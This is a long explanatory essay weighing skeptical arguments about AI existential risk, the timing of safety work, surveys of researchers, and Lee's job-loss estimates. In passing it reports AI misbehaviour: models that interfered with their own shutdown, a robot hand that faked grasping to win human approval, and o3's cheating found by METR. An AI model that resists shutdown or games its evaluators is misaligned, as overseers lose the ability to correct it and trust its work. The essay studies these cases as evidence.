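| | It will be built | It may come soon | Its goals may be wrong | People may be unable to correct it | Preparing now helps |
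|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Lee | | Disputed | | | Disputed |
| Marcus and Davis | Disputed for deep learning alone | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed by Davis |
| Mitchell | Disputed in part | Disputed | Disputed | | Disputed |
| Shane | | Disputed | Her examples support it | | |

Most of what these writers said about brittleness concerns whether and when very capable AI will come. A program that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich is clearly not about to take over the world, but you can infer little from its mistake about what a program that never made such mistakes would try to do. Only the arguments about motives, common sense and testing address that question.

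Brittleness even gives some support to the worry about wrong goals. The network that looked for blurry backgrounds scored well even though it had learned the wrong rule. A far more capable system could learn a wrong goal in the same way and pursue it much more effectively.

Doubts about capability lower the estimated overall risk. Halving the estimated chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century also halves the estimated chance that it causes a disaster this century. But a risk that falls from 10% to 5% is still very large.

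### Russell's doubts about deep learning

Russell shared many of the skeptics' doubts. According to the Future of Life Institute's transcript of his June 2020 debate with Pinker, he said that unless researchers brought back AI's older ideas, such as reasoning and knowledge, "we're going to hit a wall". Pinker fully agreed, and thought that deep learning had in some ways already hit it.

Russell's reasons were much like those of Marcus and Davis. A child can learn what a giraffe is from one crude drawing in a picture book, he said, while a deep-learning system needs thousands or millions of examples. He thought a machine could not learn what to do next directly from a record of everything it had seen, because the universe did not contain enough data. He just smiled when people told him that deep-learning systems would become more intelligent than humans if they were made a thousand times bigger.

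He expected machines to understand language in a simplified way by the end of the decade, but only by combining deep learning with symbolic and probabilistic methods. So he underestimated deep learning, much as the skeptics did.

He was also cautious about dates, and although he was one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, he expected it later than most of his colleagues did. He was "reasonably confident" that it would arrive by the end of the century. By his account, most experts expected it around the middle of the century, with researchers in China guessing about 20 years and those in the United States and Europe about 40.

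This had already caused confusion in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the survey had no question about threats. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They added that Bostrom thought expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore climate change.

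It is also possible to doubt the premise about misalignment while accepting the one about capability. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes a researcher who doubted the standard case for misalignment. He observed that engineers can train machines to recognize faces and fly helicopters without specifying exactly how, and suggested that machines might learn people's preferences in the same way. He still thought that work on AI safety was a better use of a career than most alternatives, partly because so few people were doing it.

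### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google. He was at the Chinese search company Baidu when he told Splinter, in the interview *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonize Mars, and in a few hundred years overcrowding and pollution there might be killing them, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

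Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. When to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive, and people can't know in advance how long it will take. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because hardly anyone was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

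Russell was right that distance alone is a bad reason to wait. But Ng also told Splinter that evil AI was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that", and Russell's asteroid analogy doesn't address this second reason. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, so engineers know what they have to push and roughly how hard, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would be made of.

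Dafoe and Russell cite the example of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good warning against relying on experts who say that something is far off. But it also supports Ng's position, because a reactor safety engineer would have had very little to work on before Szilard's idea.

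### What it costs to wait

Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years, and that preparing for it takes 30 years. If people start now, they will be late only if it arrives in the first 30 years, which is a 30% chance. If they wait 20 years, they won't be ready until year 50, and the chance of being late rises to 50%. The delay adds 20 percentage points to the risk even though superintelligence is, on average, 50 years away.

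This assumes that a year of work now achieves as much as a year of work later, which the philosopher Toby Ord doubted, though he took the risk very seriously. In his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he argued that people see dangers less clearly the further off they are. Early research might therefore address the wrong danger, or the wrong part of it. It might also be wasted because other people would have done it anyway, or because later tools would make it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

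He made an exception for work that sets a better direction or increases what people can do later, such as training researchers or persuading others to join. An early hour of such work might produce a hundred hours of work later. The last two rows below apply these ideas to the example, with an invented figure for the benefit of training.

| Plan | Ready in year | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
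| Start now, with early work as useful as later work | 30 | 30% |
| Do nothing for 20 years, then start | 50 | 50% |
| Start now, but work in the first 20 years is only a tenth as useful | 48 | 48% |
| Spend 20 years training people, so that the job then takes 15 years | 35 | 35% |

If Ord was right about specific research, 20 years of it saves only two years later on. This is the strongest form of Ng's point, though Ord himself wanted more work on the problem. But the last row suggests that starting early can still be worthwhile if people choose the right sort of work.

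The economist Robin Hanson wanted to delay even research on the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asked what would have happened if someone in the year 1000 had set people to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thought it would be crazy to build a field of research so long before anyone could use it. People who wait know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it.

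Hanson accepted that engineers study failures that have never happened, as when the designers of a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst. But they need a detailed design to do this. Russell's engineer who worries about molten sodium touching water has a reactor plan to look at, whereas in 2019 nobody had a plan for a superintelligent machine.

Hanson also rejected the assumption that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year. He agreed that if it could appear suddenly at any time, people would have to prepare early. Even if the average wait were two centuries, the half-percent chance each year would be high enough to act on. But he thought innovation mostly consists of many small steps, so people could predict the date fairly well. If AI will take 200 years, give or take 10%, it can't arrive before year 180, so people who need 30 years to prepare lose nothing by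 waiting until year 140.

That reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing roughly how far away AI is. Hanson estimated a century or more, and progress since then has been far faster than that estimate implied. Someone who had waited for an unmistakable sign, such as ChatGPT in late 2022, would have had only a few years before AI began to speed up research at a leading laboratory.

Early work also has drawbacks. Ng, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, claimed that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to misallocate resources, and that lost jobs were a more serious problem. Hanson worried that people who had heard too many false alarms would ignore a real one. Pinker told Russell that clever people were working on AI takeover when they were needed on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He particularly objected to the argument that human extinction would be so bad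 that even a tiny chance of it deserves attention. By that logic, he said, people should also take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

The two sides disagreed less about what to do than their rhetoric suggested. Hanson thought that 100 people, or perhaps even ten, should be thinking about AI risk in general terms, and he complained mainly about the many thousands of enthusiasts. Russell ends his chapter on the debate with a joke, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) repeats with approval. In it, skeptics and believers both say that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but they make the two points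 in opposite order.

### Davis's one in a hundred

Of the skeptical authors, Ernest Davis gave the most specific estimate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), recorded a month before *Rebooting AI* came out, he put the chance at less than 1% that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within the next 200 years. He also said he would be surprised if AI reached human level across the board within 50 years.

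Davis's doubts about capability alone can't explain why he put the chance of AI becoming a major problem by itself within 200 years below 1%. He thought researchers would need decades to solve the main problems once they had turned to the right methods, and 200 years is a long time. If he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving in that period, he would have to believe that, once it arrived, it had less than a 2% chance of becoming a major problem by itself to keep the total below 1%. Most of his confidence therefore came from his view that people could control it.

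His reasons were mostly those of his 2014 review: people could give a machine ordinary morals and an off switch, and intelligence alone would not make it all-powerful. He said that Bostrom, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and, to some extent, Russell seemed to believe that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". But if you put a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, he said, the villagers could still kill him.

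He found Russell's proposal to make machines unsure of human goals "too clever by half". He worried more about ordinary incompetence, and recommended ordinary safety engineering to address it. He considered cybercrime, insecure internet-connected devices, fake news and autonomous weapons much more urgent. He saw a significant chance that advanced AI would become a serious threat if nobody tried to prevent it, but thought almost all of that danger came from people who would misuse it.

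In some ways Davis was more cautious than the people he criticized. He thought researchers should never build robots that can cheaply reproduce themselves, because they could multiply out of control as rabbits did in Australia. He also wanted researchers to avoid building any machine they had reason to think was conscious, because they would then have to ask whether it was ethical to turn it off.

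Asked what would change his mind, Davis gave two main answers. The first was startling progress on understanding, which would shorten his timeline and make the problem harder. For example, he said he would be impressed by a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it, which language models now do easily. The second was evidence that certain types of AI inherently turned toward malevolence or purposes of their own, which he considered wildly unlikely. The models that interfered with their own shutdown are weak evidence of this at most, since they were trying to finish a task people had given them.

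### Safety work before language models

Hanson and Ng doubted that early work would be useful, and it is now possible to check. At least one early project was very useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by long-term safety, looked for a way to train a system on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily score. One of their tasks was a backflip by a simulated robot:

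1. The robot tries out random movements.
2. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions become the robot's score.
4. The robot practices to raise its score, and the person compares new clips.

The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the same method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI developed ChatGPT from this work.

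In the 2017 project, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. A system trained on human approval learns to get approval, whether or not it has done the job. A year earlier, other researchers had warned that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Both groups had identified the basic problem behind the cheating that METR later found in o3, and they did so without a language model to study.

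According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a history of the debate by a longtime participant, other AI researchers eventually took up alignment because its methods were useful for large language models, not because they had come to fear extinction. Interest surged from 2020. The work that attracted them tried to make existing AI safer, while many of the more fundamental problems remain unsolved. This partly supports Hanson, because the backflip researchers were working on a concrete system and were only a few years early.

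Russell's more abstract approach has had less direct use. His machine treats an order as evidence of what a person wants, and it needs to start with a range of possible wants. Slate Star Codex retells his example of a robot that learns that its owner values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will lead the robot to that answer if its starting range leaves it out, but if the range includes every possibility, the robot learns only what she wants at 12:08 a.m. on a particular day while standing in her bedroom. Russell admitted that no working machine solved this. Language models have made the problem much easier, because they are trained on enough writing about people to predict which possibilities are plausible. That is what Ord meant when he warned that later tools might make early research unnecessary.

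Progress of this kind has reassured some specialists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

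The early work may also have had a drawback that neither Ng nor Hanson mentioned. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the leading laboratories, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned "alignment research" toward making their models more capable. The method from the backflip experiment helped turn a text predictor into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, and this brought in money to build more powerful models. The essay leaves uncertain whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. If it has, some of the people who began preparing earliest are partly responsible for there being less time to do so.

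## How the books portrayed people who fear AI

Lee gave the fairest short description of the people who fear superintelligence. *AI Superpowers* divides those who write about AI's future into utopians and dystopians. Lee explains that the dystopians fear a machine with a goal such as reversing global warming would wipe out people who were in its way, perhaps by accident. They do not expect robots to turn evil and hunt people down, as in the *Terminator* films, and they accept that a machine designed by people would lack the instincts for survival and domination that evolution gave to animals. Lee disagreed with Bostrom and Russell about how soon such a machine might come, but he described their view accurately, mostly in terms they could have used themselves.

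Seven months earlier, Pinker had described the same people as the latest in an old line of doomsayers. In a newspaper essay adapted from his chapter, he wrote that forecasts of the end times are a staple of psychics, televangelists, "nut cults" and men with sandwich boards saying "Repent!" He counted Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster as versions of one story, in which people suffer for their technological pride. He added that rich technologists had funded institutes "dedicated to discovering new existential threats". He also wrote of "tech prophecy". In *Enlightenment Wars*, a January 2019 reply to his critics, he called the feared takeover the "Robopocalypse" and human-replacing AGI "a sci-fi fantasy".

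Mitchell coins a mocking word for the worriers, the "superintelligentsia", but she also summarizes Bostrom's and Russell's arguments at some length before answering them. Her book opens with a frightened Hofstadter, whom she plainly admires. Marcus and Davis joke that anyone afraid of a robot attack should close the door, because the robots of 2019 had such trouble with doorknobs. Shane reassures her readers about Skynet and pays little attention to Bostrom or Russell. Jokes about film robots are a fair answer to people who got their fears from films, but a reader could finish either of these last two books without learning that the best-known worriers did not have such robots in mind.

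### Prophets and Luddites

Pinker's portrait is wrong about what people who fear AI want. In 2003 Bostrom recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, which a prophet of doom or a Luddite would not do. He also wrote a "Letter from Utopia", in which a future being describes its blissful life. In their 2020 debate, which the Future of Life Institute published, Russell told Pinker that advanced AI could make almost anything as easy to get as a plane ticket. His example was a trip to Australia, which two hundred years ago might have taken ten years and thousands of people, with an 80% chance of death, and can now be booked on a phone. He hoped that AI would make surgery and railways as easy to get in countries whose entire health budget would only pay to train one American neurosurgeon.

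Other critics accused the worriers of Luddism more directly. Oren Etzioni compared Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars. Russell answered that nuclear engineers who worry about a meltdown are not against electricity. He added that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had raised concerns about AI, and nobody could call them ignorant of computers.

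Pinker had a stronger case when he complained that some talk of superintelligence amounts to magic. He borrowed an example from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in which Isaac Newton is handed an iPhone and is so astonished that he might also expect it to run forever without charging and to turn lead into gold. Likewise, people who imagine a technology far beyond their own don't know its limits, so nothing they say about it can be proved wrong. Russell partly agreed, telling Pinker that some ideas in circulation were physically impossible, such as a machine that knows what you will say at a particular millisecond a hundred years from now.

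Russell and Pinker each accused the other of attacking straw men. Russell said that he knew of no serious thinker who feared a machine with a built-in will to dominate, and that Bostrom never considered paperclips a likely way for humanity to end. Pinker replied that he had taken care to avoid straw men, and that his example of a machine that gives people tumors in order to cure cancer came from Russell's own book. Both were right about their examples. But Pinker treated the tumors as a forecast, although Russell had used them to illustrate what happens when a goal leaves something out.

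Russell could be unfair too. His 2019 article accuses AI researchers of "denial" and tribalism. It begins with some very weak skeptical arguments, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, although Pinker and Mitchell had better ones.

### The harm that alarm can do

Pinker also objected to the prophets on practical grounds. He gives several reasons to think that worrying about a terrible risk can do more harm than just leading people to take precautions they didn't need.

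A false alarm about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and another about Saddam Hussein developing nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the debate with Russell, Pinker added that fear had led governments to overregulate or ban genetically modified crops.

These were harmful mistakes, but in the first two cases governments were afraid of an enemy and armed themselves or attacked, whereas Russell was asking engineers to design their machines differently. Ignoring a risk can also hold a technology back, as Russell said of nuclear power. He notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl accident. Some warnings have also worked. Pinker himself lists the hole in the ozone layer among the problems the world has dealt with, and governments acted on it because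 scientists had warned them.

Pinker called the fear of AI a 21st-century version of the panic over the Y2K bug, his favorite example of a false alarm. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so experts warned that on January 1, 2000, computers would read the year as 1900 and that banks, power plants and aircraft might fail. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, where he could have seen the failures first, and nothing happened. Little went wrong even in the many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared, which is good evidence that the worst predictions were wrong.

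According to the philosopher Émile Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (Torres, 2018), the *New York Times* article and video that Pinker cited for the Y2K story were more balanced than his account, describing legitimate concerns as well as exaggeration. The video reported the US Senate's conclusion that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they might have overspent by 30%. The work on the bug also helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the September 11 attacks. Y2K was a real problem that people exaggerated, so it doesn't show that a warning about AI must be unfounded.

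Pinker writes that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, so a vivid story about robots may worry them as much as climate change does. In the debate he mentioned the 1970s fear of running out of petroleum, when the real problem turned out to be too much of it. Russell answered that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change. He said that when biologists learned to engineer organisms, they spent a lot of time on ways to avoid creating new diseases, and he wanted AI researchers to take similar precautions. This is a good reply about money and researchers, because AI safety used very little of either in 2020, but a weaker one about public attention, which a frightening story can take up at no cost.

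**Fatalism.** Pinker thought the greatest danger was that people would give up. If they believed humanity was doomed anyway, they might see no reason to do without fossil fuels. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

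The survey can't show that warnings made people selfish, because gloomy people may just agree with gloomy statements. Torres reports the opposite, that fear for the future drew them into the field. Russell did not address fatalism in the debate, but his article describes the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable", which is little reason to give up.

Pinker's example of toxic killer gerbils is about arguments that rest on tiny chances of huge losses. Suppose that the future could hold 10¹⁶ people if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, because 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁴. Nobody can prove that the danger from gerbils is smaller than one in a trillion, so the same calculation would justify a program against gerbils, or against any other imaginable danger.

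Pinker is right that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly any expense. But the case for worrying about AI depends on it only if the chance of disaster is tiny. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 400 million of the 8 billion people alive today, not counting future people. Russell replied that nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding gerbils, which is a reason to think the chance from AI is not tiny. Pinker had already argued that any such number is only "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". That is true, but it applies equally to his own confidence that the number is small.

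### Torres against Pinker

Torres critiqued part of Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence and published a shorter version of the critique, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019), in Salon on January 26, 2019. Torres accused Pinker of falsely framing the debate as optimists against pessimists, attacking straw men, and quoting people out of context. Pinker replied within days in an email that he allowed a colleague to publish.

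| In Pinker's book | Torres's charge | Pinker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The engineer Eric Zencey" remarks that apocalyptic thinking is seductive | Zencey is a political economist who takes the threat of ecological apocalypse seriously, and says the quotation is accurate but "completely out of context" | Zencey did warn that such thinking is seductive, and deserved credit for putting it well |
| A *New York Times* article says the facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed" | The writer, Kai Bird, meant nuclear weapons, and did not think disaster inevitable | The line was an irreverent way to introduce the subject of fatalism |
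| After a catastrophe, people might grow food under lights powered by nuclear fusion | The book he cites, by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, considers only existing technology | The example was meant to be far-fetched, and the two authors had themselves ruled out existing power sources |
| Russell is among the AI experts "who are publicly skeptical" of an existential threat | Russell is one of the most prominent experts raising the alarm | Russell also wrote that there are reasons for optimism |

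Pinker defended himself by saying that he had used the quotations as apt sayings, without claiming that the people he quoted agreed with him. He could have put the same thoughts in his own words and left their names out. He also thought Torres was motivated by trying to make a career out of warning people about AI. He complained that Torres had relied on the authority of people who agreed with Torres instead of answering his arguments. Torres had quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who called Pinker's position "denialism". Pinker considered this an attempt to borrow the force of "climate denialism", and objected that 97% of climate scientists accept climate change, whereas the threat from AI is hypothetical.

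On optimism, Pinker said that he cared about things like disease, war and human rights, and that his book wasn't about colonizing the universe or uploading minds to computers. He worried about climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism. He admitted one mistake, a misspelling that Torres had pointed out. The book had used "Center" in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Pinker had corrected it in the next printing.

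Pinker's defense works fairly well for Zencey, who did say that apocalyptic thinking is seductive. It works less well for Bird, whom readers would naturally take as an example of the despair Pinker was describing. It fails for Russell, because readers assume that people on a list of skeptics are skeptics. Russell told Torres by email that this was "an incorrect characterization".

Pinker tried to justify the entry by pointing to the same article in which Russell had described the danger. Russell gave five reasons to expect that people would manage the risks, which Pinker took as evidence that the fears had been misconceived from the start. He accused Russell and others of imagining an outlandish machine with no safeguards and then announcing that it needed them, when even his food processor has a safety guard. But Russell could expect people to manage the risks and still believe they were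 real, just as a doctor can expect a treatment to work without doubting the disease. Food processors have guards because someone considered how the blade could injure a hand.

Pinker also used Russell's remark about building bridges against him, and quoted it to him in the debate. But Russell calls the usual way of building AI "simply bad engineering" in his article, so he clearly didn't think the field had reached the standard of bridge builders.

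The dispute did not convert many people. Häggström, who had explained the theory of instrumental goals to Pinker in Brussels in 2017, called Torres's essay a must-read for anyone who still considered Pinker an honest and trustworthy scholar. He loved two of Pinker's earlier books and was disappointed in him, but he was not neutral, because Torres had taken part in a research program he organized and they had written a paper together. A reader warned below his post that the essay seemed to be backfiring, since many commenters took Torres for a nitpicker. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion *critique of existential threats chapter in enlightenment now*, even readers who shared Torres's worries and criticized Pinker's use of Russell called the critique "scattergun".

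Aaronson's 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* was friendlier and discussed the arguments more. He told people to buy the book and joked that its worst factual error was the misspelling of his name in the preface. He thought critics often twisted Pinker's words into something Pinker had never meant, much as Torres accused Pinker of doing to others. Aaronson also did not think AI was humanity's most pressing problem. He expected more ordinary dangers to arrive first, and hoped that people would "survive so long to see the AI-bots become our worst problem".

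Aaronson still found Pinker's arguments weak. Like Russell's defenders, he pointed out that Pinker can't separate intelligence from motives and then count on intelligence to rule out insane goals. Pinker also argued that the physical world limits what intelligence can do. A mammoth could have reasoned the same way about the first humans, since it was much bigger and stronger, and it would have been right not to worry for a long time, but not forever. Pinker trusted programmers not to build anything so destructive, but people had built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. Aaronson thought dangerous AI would be harder to contain than bombs, because anyone can copy code.

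### What AI researchers thought

In his answer to Torres, Pinker said that most AI researchers dismissed the existential threat and that his book gave the results of a survey. The survey appears to be one that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave the worst effect, an existential catastrophe, an average probability of 8%.

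The 8% is the researchers' overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, not the share of them who were worried. Every one of them might have put the chance at about one in twelve, and someone who believes that has not dismissed the risk.

Later surveys gave similar numbers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, helped ask machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and *expert survey on ai risk* (2024) reports answers of 5–10% for every wording of the question. It also points out that in 2016 critics could fairly say that most respondents had never thought seriously about the matter. By 2023 that criticism was much harder to make, and the answers had hardly changed.

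Some researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their complaints about how the questions were framed and about funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Another suspicion was that unworried people had quit partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page. Even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. But only about 15% of those invited took part, and nobody knows what the rest would have said.

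Two more recent surveys seem to contradict each other:

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| University College London | More than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | Existential threats were not the main concern |

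*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, presents its survey results as a correction to headlines about "doomers". Its survey is by far the larger of the two, but the team asked people for their biggest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still answer "misinformation", which is already here. The two surveys' results can therefore both be true. Pinker was right only that most researchers worry more about other things and think extinction is unlikely, and he was wrong that they dismissed it. Opinion had also begun to shift by the time he debated Russell, who had just read a letter from a former president of the field's main professional association. The former president wrote that everyone had thought Russell was "nuts" five years earlier, but that he had been right.

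In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) also asked the experts which ideas they knew. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. This may be partly because people who are already worried read more about the subject. But the experts' lack of worry is still weaker evidence than Pinker supposed, because many of them had never come across one of the main arguments they were supposed to have rejected.

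## The claim that job losses are the real AI crisis

Like most of the AI researchers in a University College London survey, Lee worried more about other risks than about extinction. In *AI Superpowers* he predicts that AI will put much of the workforce out of work, concentrate wealth in a few companies and leave many people without a sense of purpose. In a passage quoted in Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract*, he calls the resulting disorder "the real underlying threat posed by artificial intelligence".

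### Setting superintelligence aside

Lee's case against worrying about superintelligence is short. AI and Faith quotes him as writing that there are "no known algorithms for AGI or a clear engineering route to get there", and that people may never achieve it. In *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) adds that AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs, each of which may take "many decades, if not centuries".

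In a 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he said the missing abilities included learning in many domains, understanding natural language, commonsense reasoning, planning, and learning from a few examples. He expected them to require a series of advances at least as big as deep learning. Language models have since acquired most of these abilities to a considerable degree.

These arguments are all about when superintelligence might arrive. Lee puts it far in the future and then changes the subject, without arguing that such a machine would have harmless goals or that people could correct it. He even told Project Syndicate that he could not guarantee that scientists would never make the breakthroughs.

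Putting job losses ahead of superintelligence can be reasonable. If one danger is fifteen years away and another is two hundred, a government should spend most of its effort on the first. In his 2017 essay *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee called questions about superhuman AI interesting but "not pressing". He thought the job crisis would come first because it needed no scientific breakthroughs, only the application of existing technology to new problems.

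AI can now do many things that Lee thought were far off, but so far there has been no mass unemployment. In November 2026, AI helped to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, while the US unemployment rate was 4%, according to the Associated Press's *November jobs report* (2026).

People can also worry about both job losses and misaligned AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the risk of misaligned AI seriously. In May 2025 he also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). That prediction is close to Lee's.

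### How Lee got to 40–50%

Lee estimated that within ten to twenty years it would be technically possible to automate 40–50% of US jobs. *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, another adaptation from the book, explains how he reached that figure. It begins with four earlier estimates, which differ widely. They come from the well-known 2013 Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), and the consulting firms PwC and McKinsey.

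| Study | What it estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US jobs that could be automated within a decade or two | 47% |
| OECD | US jobs at high risk of automation | 9% |
| PwC | US jobs at high risk by the early 2030s | 38% |
| McKinsey | Work tasks worldwide that machines could already do | About 50% |

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations. If they decided that a machine could do bookkeeping, they counted every bookkeeper as replaceable, even one who spends half the day dealing with upset suppliers. Other researchers looked at workers' individual tasks, a method that usually classifies fewer jobs as replaceable.

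Lee preferred estimates based on tasks and chose PwC's 38%. The OECD's 9% was also based on tasks, and Lee doesn't explain in the adaptation why 38% is the better figure.

Economists had asked whether a machine could take over a worker's tasks one by one. Lee thought they had missed that a start-up can also rebuild an industry so that it never needs the worker. His best example is Toutiao, a Chinese news app with no editors. An editor does dozens of things that software could not do in 2018, such as talking to reporters or judging whether an article is appropriate for its readers. Instead of trying to automate those tasks, Toutiao's founders built an algorithm that picks stories users want to read. Lee guessed that this sort of disruption would affect another 10% of US workers, especially in fast food, financial services, security and radiology.

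The rest of the calculation is simple:

1. Replacing workers directly (38%) and rebuilding industries (about 10%) add up to 48%. Lee gives this as a range of 40–50%.
2. Regulation, social friction and "plain old inertia" will slow the losses, and new jobs will make up for some of them. Lee thinks this could cut the figure in half, to net unemployment of 20–25%.
3. He adds that it might be lower still, at 10–20%.

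The answer depends heavily on the study he starts from:

| Starting figure | After adding 10 points | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 47% | 57% | 28.5% |
| PwC, 38% | 48% | 24% |
| OECD, 9% | 19% | 9.5% |

The halving is a guess too. Lee gives sensible reasons for expecting fewer losses than the technology allows, but no calculation that leads to a half instead of a tenth. In 2017, according to Quartz's *When machines control all the world's finances and run factory floors*, he had extrapolated from the Oxford study to predict that machines would take over 50% of jobs within ten years. A year later he got almost the same number from a different study and method, which suggests that he had the number in mind before he calculated it.

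Lee stressed that he was not predicting 40–50% unemployment, but some readers thought he was. Strategic Finance notes that US unemployment peaked at 24.9% in 1933 and calls this only half of what Lee foresaw as possible. The unemployment he actually forecast was at most about as high as in 1933.

Lee's experience as an investor supports the forecast less than he suggests. In the adaptation, he writes that many of the AI companies he has invested in want to replace a specific kind of worker. But according to Project Syndicate, he later reported that only a few of his firm's roughly 40 AI investments would threaten jobs.

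### Why new jobs might not come in time

The usual reply to such forecasts is that earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed. Lee accepted this for the steam engine and electricity, which let factories divide one craftsman's work into simple tasks for dozens of people. But he noted that economists often blame information technology for lost factory jobs and growing inequality. He thought AI would be more like information technology, and would spread within a generation instead of a century. At a Computer History Museum event, he said he expected unemployment to take 20–25 years to level off, and many more interesting jobs to take 30–40 years to appear.

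He expected inequality to grow even among people who kept their jobs. A company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data, so one firm may end up with most of the profits. The safest jobs are at opposite ends of the pay scale. The work of chief executives and home-care nurses is hard to automate, but displaced workers can compete for the nurses' jobs much more easily, which would hold down the nurses' pay.

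### Safe and unsafe jobs

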